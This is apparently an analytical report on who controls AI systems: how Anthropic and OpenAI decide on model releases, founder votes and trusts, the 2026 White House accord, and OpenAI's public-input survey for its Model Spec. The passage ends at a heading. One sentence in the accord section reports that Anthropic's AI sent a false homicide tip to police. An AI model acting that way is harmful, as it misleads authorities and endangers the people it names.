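# Centralised Control of AI and the Limits of Public Participation in Its Oversight

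## What it means for the public to take part in AI oversight

Public participation in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who neither build nor run an AI system take part in deciding whether it should exist, what it is for, when it goes into use and on whom, and when it should stop. The idea has two main roots. One is American city planning in the 1960s, when residents of poor districts fought officials over who controlled the rebuilding of their neighbourhoods. The other is participatory design, which *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces to joint projects that researchers and trade unions ran in Scandinavia in the 1970s so that workers could influence how automation changed their jobs.

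Control over AI is mostly centralised: one organisation, either a company or a public agency, decides a system's purpose, design, release and use. Companies have this control because they own their systems. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) chooses the training data, decides which requests the model will refuse, sets the release date and can change the product overnight. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that few companies hold this position partly because training a large language model takes so much computing power that it suits markets with few sellers.

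Administrative control rests on public authority. A welfare office that scores claimants for fraud risk uses powers the law already gave it, and a claimant who dislikes the score cannot take the claim elsewhere. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that technical choices in such systems can include political decisions that nobody debated, for instance when a risk model treats whole types of family as dangerous. Corporate and administrative control often overlap, since agencies buy AI from companies, but an agency answers, at least on paper, to elected politicians, while a company answers to its owners and to whatever law applies.

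People often confuse participation, contestability and oversight. For example, a city housing office might want software to rank applicants for flats. Participation means having a say in a decision before it is made, as when tenants vote on whether the office should buy the software. Contestability means that outsiders can challenge a decision and have it changed, as when a family that the software ranked low appeals and a reviewer moves it up the list. Oversight means checking what the organisation does, with some power to require a correction, as when a city auditor tests the rankings every year and can order the office to fix them. The office could offer any one of these without the others, so a family could win its appeal even if tenants had never discussed the system's purpose.

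Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, similarly distinguish individual rights from collective power over a system's objectives, data and acceptable risks. They treat the right to an explanation and the right to contest an AI decision as individual entitlements, useful for correcting an output. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates four things that people mean by "democratising" AI: wider use of it, wider involvement in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over how it is governed. A free chatbot, for example, widens use without giving its users a say in how the company runs it.

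### Where the decisions fall

An AI system passes through a series of decision points. Practice varies by country and sector, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Decision point | Who normally decides | Formal role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Company executives and investors, or an agency's leadership | Rarely any, apart from laws that ban a few uses in advance |
| Purpose | Product managers or agency officials | Usually none beyond consultation that the organiser chooses to hold |
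| Data | The developer and its data suppliers | Some individual rights over personal data; seldom a collective say |
| Training | The developer | None as a rule; workers and users supply feedback without setting the goal |
| Release | Company executives | Little for the public; regulators have powers in some places, and outside testers mostly work by agreement |
| Purchase by a public body | Procurement officials | A public vote by an elected body, where a law requires one |
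| Use on a person | The agency or firm that runs the system | Notice, explanation or appeal in some cases, mostly after the decision |
| Withdrawal | The owner or the agency | Indirect: a court, regulator or legislature can force it |

Formal roles for ordinary people are mostly near the bottom of the table, at the stages when a system is bought and when it is used on someone. By then the developer has fixed the purpose, the data and the model, so an outsider who objects to any of these does so after the decision has been made.

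Even ambitious legislation leaves the early stages mostly to the developer's discretion. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, quote two recitals of the European Union's AI Act, which tell providers to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and say that organisations deploying high-risk systems "could involve" them. Recitals explain a law's aims but are not binding by themselves. Elmqvist and colleagues also concede that no community process can realistically overcome the capital and scale needed to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build more specialised products. They look for participation where a school or a factory adapts an existing model to its own work. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves the most consequential choices to the companies that train foundation models.

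### Arnstein's ladder

The standard measure of how much power participants have is the ladder of participation, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser who had worked on federal urban programmes. The ladder has eight rungs, and the examples below apply them to AI.

1. Manipulation: the organiser recruits people to lend their names to a decision it has already made, for instance through an "AI community board" that only ever meets to applaud.
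2. Therapy: the organiser treats objections as a fault in the objectors and sets out to cure them, perhaps with classes on overcoming fear of AI.
3. Informing: information flows one way. A police force announces that it now uses face recognition.
4. Consultation: people answer a survey or speak at a hearing, and the organiser has no duty to act on what they say.
5. Placation: a few outsiders receive seats or advisory roles, but insiders can outvote or ignore them.
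6. Partnership: both sides share the agenda and the final decision, so neither can change the plan alone.
7. Delegated power: the authority hands the main say on some matter to the participants, such as a veto for tenants over the housing software.
8. Citizen control: the participants run the whole process, including its budget and its rules.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. One of the bottom two is therapy, and *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, a review of the literature, describes a close modern equivalent in which experts take a demand for participation as proof that they have not explained their policy well enough.

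Arnstein's ladder ranks how much power people have over a decision, but it does not rank the decisions themselves. This limitation matters a good deal for AI. Users who fully control the layout of an app's settings page stand on the top rung, yet they have less influence over the system than a panel that only advises on whether to build it. Public participation therefore has to be judged by both the rung people occupy and the decision they take part in.

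### What participatory AI projects have offered

The fullest evidence on practice comes from Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), who examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. Their paper, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, sorts the projects along a spectrum that draws on Arnstein's work but replaces her rungs with four modes: consulting people, including them in discussion of options that others have defined, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. Most projects fell at the consulting end, roughly Arnstein's fourth rung.

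All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, such as the wording of explanations. Only 8 let them comment on the model itself, for instance on which features it used or what its thresholds were, and only 8 involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Sixty-eight projects used surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods to elicit preferences, and 57 of those heard from people just once. Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end. No project let participants rule out AI as the solution.

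That zero is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues built their sample. They searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project in which the community talked the team out of using AI would be unlikely to produce one. The sampling does not explain the finding about one-off contact. These were mostly research projects by people who had sought out participation, so one would not expect ordinary commercial development to score higher.

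According to Elmqvist and colleagues, a second group of researchers (Corbett and colleagues, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder directly to recent participatory AI work and found that most projects informed or consulted people, while few shared or handed over control. The first group reached much the same result with a different measure.

In interviews, researchers in companies, universities and public bodies told Delgado and colleagues that deadlines, budgets and targets from above had cut down their plans for participation, and that often they could discuss only how to deploy the AI, not whether to. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," and added that this was better than nothing. That may be true, but two hours with a designer who has already settled the AI's purpose is weak evidence that the public took part.

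### Why the public should have a say

The most direct argument for public participation is that people should have a say in what rules them. Mushkani and colleagues point to AI that shapes access to loans and university places, and argue that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people who will live with them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts a strong version of this principle, that people affected by an activity ought to control it, but acknowledges difficulties. It is hard to say who is affected and how much, states are unlikely to give votes to non-citizens, and there are thousands of algorithms, many of them trivial.

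Another argument for participation is that the people affected by a system know things its designers don't. A claimant who gets a letter demanding repayment of a benefit knows that the income figure in it is wrong, while a designer looking at a dataset may not. Mushkani and colleagues borrow here from Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that expert redevelopment of American cities ignored what residents knew about their own streets. In AI, Elmqvist and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which contributors without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. The project is good evidence that outsiders can supply knowledge AI researchers lack, but it bears less directly on oversight because the contributors were building a system, not checking one that somebody else controlled.

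The remaining argument is about legitimacy. People who lose out from a decision need a reason to accept it, and technical competence does not provide one. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that standards bodies and professional circles that most people cannot enter now decide questions of value, such as what counts as fair. But an organisation may also use consultation to make a decision look legitimate when the consultation could not have changed it, a practice known as participation-washing. Company consultations on the behaviour of AI models are open to the same suspicion, and the test is whether a response could have changed the product.

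The arguments for public participation support different arrangements. If the aim is to learn what the public knows, a survey can be enough, provided the designer listens well. Giving people a say requires a vote or a veto. Legitimacy might come from participation or from a law passed by an elected parliament, and much of the dispute about democratising AI concerns the second possibility.

### What the polls found in 2026

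In polls throughout 2026, Americans said they wanted firmer control of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report published on 30 September, found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. Most adults (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

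*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September in which 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control.

Quinnipiac's pollsters noted that their survey followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of this may be temporary alarm. But earlier polls had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from July, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one.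 Only 9% believed that industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public.

All of this is demand for oversight, which is different from demand to participate in it. When Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, independent experts outside government and industry came first. Pollsters have seldom asked whether people want a say themselves. The closest poll is Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), in which most respondents doubted that they had any influence over how AI is governed. But people who feel powerless may still prefer to leave oversight to a competent regulator.

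### Should AI be democratised?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would find that preference reasonable. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He objects to broad, direct participation rather than to democracy itself.

One of Himmelreich's five objections concerns the resources that participation demands. A city that runs fifty AI systems, each with the eight decision points in the table, would have four hundred occasions for a public meeting. Himmelreich argues that such demands lead to injustices of their own. For example, a retired lawyer can attend while a night-shift cleaner with two children cannot, and the lawyer's views then pass for the public's. Participants may also decide badly. They lack expertise, they may overlook harms that are hard to picture, and a majority can approve a system that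 mistreats a minority.

Himmelreich denies that AI justifies costs like these. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the argument, people can demand a democratic say where power coerces them, pervades their lives or binds them into a common scheme of cooperation. Software that a judge consults adds no coercion beyond the court's own, so the demand for legitimacy falls on the court, which is already subject to legislation and appeal. New participatory bodies for AI would duplicate that structure. Himmelreich would rather make existing administrative and executive institutions more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes a related position, preferring indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could be costly and place a heavy burden on citizens.

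Maas and Moreno Inglés concede that participation is expensive and that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable, and they defend involving representative groups instead. But they disagree about coercion, arguing that nobody can opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts all depend on it, so AI coerces people in a broader sense even if no single system does. They also reject blaming "society" for effects that a system's designers helped to build in.

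Maas and Moreno Inglés's main argument is about arbitrary power. A benevolent dictator may treat every subject well, but the subjects remain at the dictator's mercy because nothing obliges the dictator to continue. They see a milder version of this in participatory design, where the developer chooses whom to invite, which suggestions to take and when to stop asking, so participants have no power of their own. They trace this discretion to unequal ownership of data and computing power. They propose legal "teeth": a trained independent party with a mandatory place in the design process, a duty on developers to disclose what people said and how they used it, and a right for participants to contest the result. They also recommend exploring other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives.

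The reply is weakest on coercion. People in modern cities can't opt out of electricity either, but the usual response has been regulation and public utilities, and few have called for residents to help design the grid. The fact that AI is unavoidable is a reason to govern it, but it does not follow that the public should govern it directly. The argument from arbitrary power is much better, because it identifies what was missing from most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, which was any obligation to respond to what participants said.

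Himmelreich's objection from cost succeeds against mass involvement in every decision, but it has little force against a small, paid, representative group that considers one large question, such as whether a city should use face recognition at all. That kind of question also requires little engineering knowledge. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that democratic control need not involve the public in every technical decision, and that a deliberating group can hear from experts, provided it hears competing ones, since a single set of experts could capture the group.

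The claim that existing institutions may suffice depends on whether they have authority over the decision in question. They often do when the decision belongs to a public agency, since a legislature can forbid a purchase and a court can strike down a decision. The claim looked weak for frontier developers in the United States in the autumn of 2026. Austin (2026), in the opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes federal policy made through a voluntary accord between the White House and the companies, alongside a safety coordination body that the companies were funding themselves. The companies modelled this body on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works under a government commission, but Austin notes that the new body had no equivalent commission above it. Himmelreich could fairly answer that this calls for a better Congress rather than many public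 workshops.

Himmelreich and his critics are closer on this point than their titles suggest, because "teeth" have to come from a statute, and a statute comes from the existing institutions on which Himmelreich relies. They still disagree about what the statute should contain. Himmelreich would strengthen the officials who act for the public, while Maas and Moreno Inglés would also give affected people provisions they could invoke against the developer. The second approach does not guarantee influence, since the independence of an outside party in the design process depends on who appoints and pays it.

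Changing who owns the system raises a similar difficulty. If taxi drivers own their dispatch software through a cooperative, they gain control of it but their passengers do not.

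## Who holds the deciding votes inside AI companies

At the largest AI developers, even shareholders have little control. One example is the decision to release a powerful model, which is usually the last chance to stop it before the public uses it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, employees test the model and executives decide whether to release it. Above the executives, each company has a small body meant to protect its mission. OpenAI's can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's works mainly by choosing directors.

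### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic assesses its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules the company wrote for itself on catastrophic risks. Staff test what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance.

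Executives then make the decision under the supervision of the board of directors, but it is unclear when the board itself must agree. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that the company's prospectus left unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the question to go to the board. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a certain capability, which they think would be a small burden on the company.

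The policy does require higher approval in one case. If executives justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, both the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the Risk Report. Executives might argue, for example, that a model good at hacking adds little danger because a rival already sells one that is equally good. But they don't need this argument, or the approval that comes with it, if they conclude that the overall risk is low.

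According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), an April 2026 update strengthened the Trust's position. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers the company selects, and receives regular briefings. These powers are useful for oversight, but none lets the Trust veto a release.

Version 3.0 also removed an implied promise that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The company now argues that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning and point out that an escape clause had always weakened the promise. Still, outsiders could once accuse Anthropic of breaking its word if it pressed on. The company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

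### The founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work together.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
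|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
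| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, so any four of them can decide the result, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Even if every other shareholder backed a resolution requiring independent approval of each new model, four founders could defeat it. When the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

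The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would keep that majority after giving the equity away and after any new issue of shares. It lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

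Anthropic priced the new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion sold (Anthropic, 2026). Investors therefore paid about $93.5 billion for shares that, according to the prospectus, will generally not affect the outcome of any vote.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the company's founders. It has five trustee seats, and the trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of management and investors. They own no equity in the company, so they would not profit as shareholders if a risky release sold well.

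Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called relying on five such people a gamble on their character. A trustee's independence from management can also be brief. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly while on the Trust, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrelling with it.

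Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the Trust's authority goes. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported in October that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reads the prospectus as denying trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it appoints. A trustee who objected to a release would then have to persuade or replace those directors, perhaps in the few days before the launch.

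For part of 2026, the Trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), reviewed each board seat in early October, before the listing. One of the Trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced them, leaving three directors from the Trust and three from shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie. The trustees could have restored the Trust's majority at any time by filling the seat.

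Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust even when it does act. Because the Trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

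### How OpenAI decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, require changes to safety procedures, and halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

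The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. The Foundation has owned 26% of the business since a restructuring in October 2025, as Stokel-Walker reports from OpenAI's account of its structure. That stake would not normally be enough for control, but the Foundation also has a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

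OpenAI's committee can block the release of a particular model, a power that published descriptions do not attribute to Anthropic's Trust. The committee's independence is more doubtful. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, so they supervise decisions they took part in. The Foundation's stake also rises in value when the business does well. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

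OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between its two boards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. These appointments help because a company director who had approved a product launch would find it awkward to halt it as a committee member. But the Foundation has no shareholders or public electorate to choose its board, so its directors, like Anthropic's trustees, are a small group that chooses its own new members.

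### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

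The directors had acted within their powers. Employees and investors had no formal vote on the chief executive, yet together they reversed the directors' decision within a week, because the staff had somewhere else to go and the company would have been worth little without them. The public had no comparable way to put pressure on either side.

This is imperfect evidence about whether a safety committee could stop a model. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees might accept a delay to one product more readily than the loss of their chief executive. But a long halt could threaten the company's income and the value of employees' shares, and the committee would then face much the same pressure as the board did in 2023.

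### How attorneys general gained leverage over OpenAI

The committee's authority to halt a release is now written into an agreement with public officials as well as company policy. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise what charities do with their assets. Because the non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of both states could examine its plan to turn the commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI wanted the conversion partly to make raising money easier. A lawsuit by either attorney general could have stalled the plan.

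An earlier version of the plan would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. OpenAI dropped that version in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. In October it signed the memorandum with California, which set out the state's conditions for not objecting to the restructuring, including the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power to halt a release. Delaware completed its own review at the same time. Aprill considers the result stronger than the earlier proposals, but warns that outsiders will struggle to judge how well it works because the company has to publish so little.

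This is the clearest case in which people outside a frontier developer changed who could stop a release. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters had at least an indirect connection to the outcome, although they had no say on the terms. The attorneys general had this unusual opportunity because OpenAI had charitable assets and needed the two states not to object. An attorney general has no such opportunity with a developer that began as an ordinary company.

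### Meta and ordinary shareholder control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and no trust or foundation has authority over them. Meta has this structure, but its founder, chair and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta's staff advised against releasing a model and Zuckerberg disagreed, the only people inside the company with formal power to intervene would be the directors, whom he can replace.

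Anthropic and OpenAI have added at least one body that can disagree with the chief executive and stay in place. Founder control is not unique to AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Investors have some reason to tolerate this, since Ritter found that technology companies with this structure had outperformed comparable stocks over their first three years.

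Microsoft gives each share one vote, so its investors could in principle replace the board over a reckless release. But this would be control by wealth, since a pension fund with ten million shares has ten million votes and a person harmed by the company's AI has none unless they own stock. Abolishing founders' special shares at other companies would transfer power to large investors, who may well prefer an earlier release.

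### What computing costs

Few groups could set up a rival developer with a more democratic constitution, because computing costs so much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure from Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the larger figure equals about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company expects its revenue to rise well above that rate, and lenders and suppliers have to believe it will.

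Only technology giants and the start-ups they supply and finance can make promises on this scale, which are beyond the means of a university, a city or a cooperative. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, but a company that needs a partner's money or data centres still has reason to listen to that partner.

Cost does not explain how a company distributes power internally. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars from the public while seven people kept the majority of general votes, so its need for capital did not force it to give investors control. A government could require existing companies to give public representatives a say over releases, and would not need to build its own data centre to do so.

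### The White House accord

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement under which the companies regulate themselves. Austin's account of the surrounding events makes the accord look like a bargain.

The companies wanted permission to cooperate. They had complained for weeks that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, prevented them from coordinating on safety. The accord appears to give federal approval for regular meetings to set safety standards. It also spared them new legislation, at least for now.

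The administration wanted development to continue at full speed, and Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow it. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law, revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed the chairman to a new task force on AI. Austin argues that the government can now approve the cooperation it likes and threaten enforcement against the rest, including any joint decision to slow down.

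In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

Congress did not vote on the accord, and users, workers and the people whom AI systems assess had no public process for commenting on it. Polls that year found that most Americans wanted the government to require safety standards. The accord had some democratic authority because the president is elected, but the public could not influence its terms beforehand. It also gives citizens no right to complain to anyone if they think a company has broken it.

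The attorneys general and the White House both gained leverage because the companies wanted something from them. The attorneys general used it to obtain a power to halt releases, which they recorded in a signed public document. The White House obtained promises whose enforcement depends largely on what the administration wants at the time.

### The companies' case for keeping control

Companies defend their control partly by arguing that outside oversight is too slow. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects review before release because even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Amodei has called the legislative process too slow to contribute to the rules that govern Claude's behaviour. Parliaments are slow, and a public vote on every model would be unworkable, but a law can give the decision to a permanent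 agency that acts within weeks. Some of the companies have proposed this kind of oversight. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a model posing a serious risk of catastrophe, and Microsoft has proposed licences for powerful models.

Confidentiality and expertise are more practical concerns. A full account of how a model could help to make a weapon might help somebody make one, and few people outside the companies know how to assess such a model. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against letting a few qualified outsiders see the evidence in confidence, as the companies accept when they host outside evaluators. Engineers also have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, because technical knowledge cannot settle that question. Altman, for example, has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's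 benefits and people's freedom to use it.

Directors also owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, which makes it hard for them to give outsiders a decision that could cost investors billions. Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened this constraint by becoming public benefit corporations. According to its prospectus, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance. Someone who lost a job or a benefit because of Claude could not sue under this rule, even though it requires the company to consider their interests.

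Anthropic says the founders' votes protect its mission. Without them, shareholders who cared only about profit could replace the directors and drop costly safety work, and the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped" to prevent this. The danger is real, and special voting shares do guard against it. They offer no protection if the founders misjudge a risk or come to value growth more than safety. The Trust exists for that case, but its members, like the founders, answer to nobody outside the company.

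The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a technology that could replace most human labour, and that Amodei and a few others have already made this choice for everybody. Companies ask the public how a model should behave but not whether to build it. Amodei replies that AI needs legitimate democratic government and has suggested that several elected governments oversee it jointly, though he warns that this would take years. Lovely answers that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, before any such arrangement would be ready.

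Lovely is right that no electorate approved the project, though the same is true of most technologies, and legislatures have been free to forbid it. But the companies' own leaders warn that this technology could cause a catastrophe, and people usually expect permission to come first when an activity could kill those who never agreed to it, as with a nuclear power station. A national vote would still leave developers in other countries free to continue. That is a reason for governments to seek an agreement with each other, but it is a poor argument for leaving the choice to four of Anthropic's founders or to Altman.

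## How AI companies collect public input and what they do with it

OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about a thousand people how an AI model should behave. Both companies keep written rules for this. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. The Model Spec covers, for example, when ChatGPT should refuse a request and how it should discuss politics. The wording of these rules matters because the models apply them by default, and many users never ask for anything different.

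Companies consult the public on these rules after deciding to build the model, and they leave decisions about its release to executives. Consultation could still give the public some influence over a product that hundreds of millions of people use, if the answers can change the rules.

### OpenAI's early experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said the results would not bind the company, at least for the time being. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes one of the funded projects, a trial with 500 Americans on divisive questions such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion.

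A chatbot first interviewed each participant about what a good answer should pay attention to. Participants then compared these values in pairs, judging which was wiser in the situation. Software combined the judgements into a "moral graph", a network that ranks values by how often people judged them wiser than others. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come first.

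These results are encouraging for a method of learning what people value. But they measure how participants felt about the process, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on the graph.

The news site OODA Loop reports that the grants programme led OpenAI to form a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It acknowledged that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives but said they had informed some changes.

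### How the 2025 survey worked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is the fullest account a frontier developer has given of how public opinion gets from a survey into a model's rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write their reasons in their own language.

Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each received 5 to 20 prompts from OpenAI on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. Each prompt came with four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and added their own.

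OpenAI then built a "Model Spec Ranker" to check whether the Spec matched participants' preferences. This AI model read the Spec and ranked the same four answers by how well they followed it. If participants ranked a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory above a gentler one and the ranker did the reverse, the difference pointed to a passage that OpenAI might need to change.

The company tried two ways of turning such differences into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for instance that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal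 intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals and chose which to adopt.

| Step | Who controlled it | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting people | OpenAI | Agree to take part |
| Choosing the prompts | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Producing the four answers | OpenAI, with its own models | Nothing |
| Judging the answers | Participants | Rank them, give reasons, add criteria |
| Applying the Spec to the answers | OpenAI's ranker | Nothing |
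| Drafting changes | An OpenAI researcher or AI model | Nothing beyond the reasons they had already given |
| Accepting or refusing changes | OpenAI staff | Nothing |
| Approving the final wording | OpenAI staff | Nothing |

Participants controlled one step out of eight. The last row is the most surprising because OpenAI could easily have shown participants the final proposals but never did. It concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Somebody who ranked a frank answer about a politician first may have liked its tone, accuracy or politics, and each reason would justify a different rule. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have found out only by going back to participants and asking them.

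### What 80% agreement means

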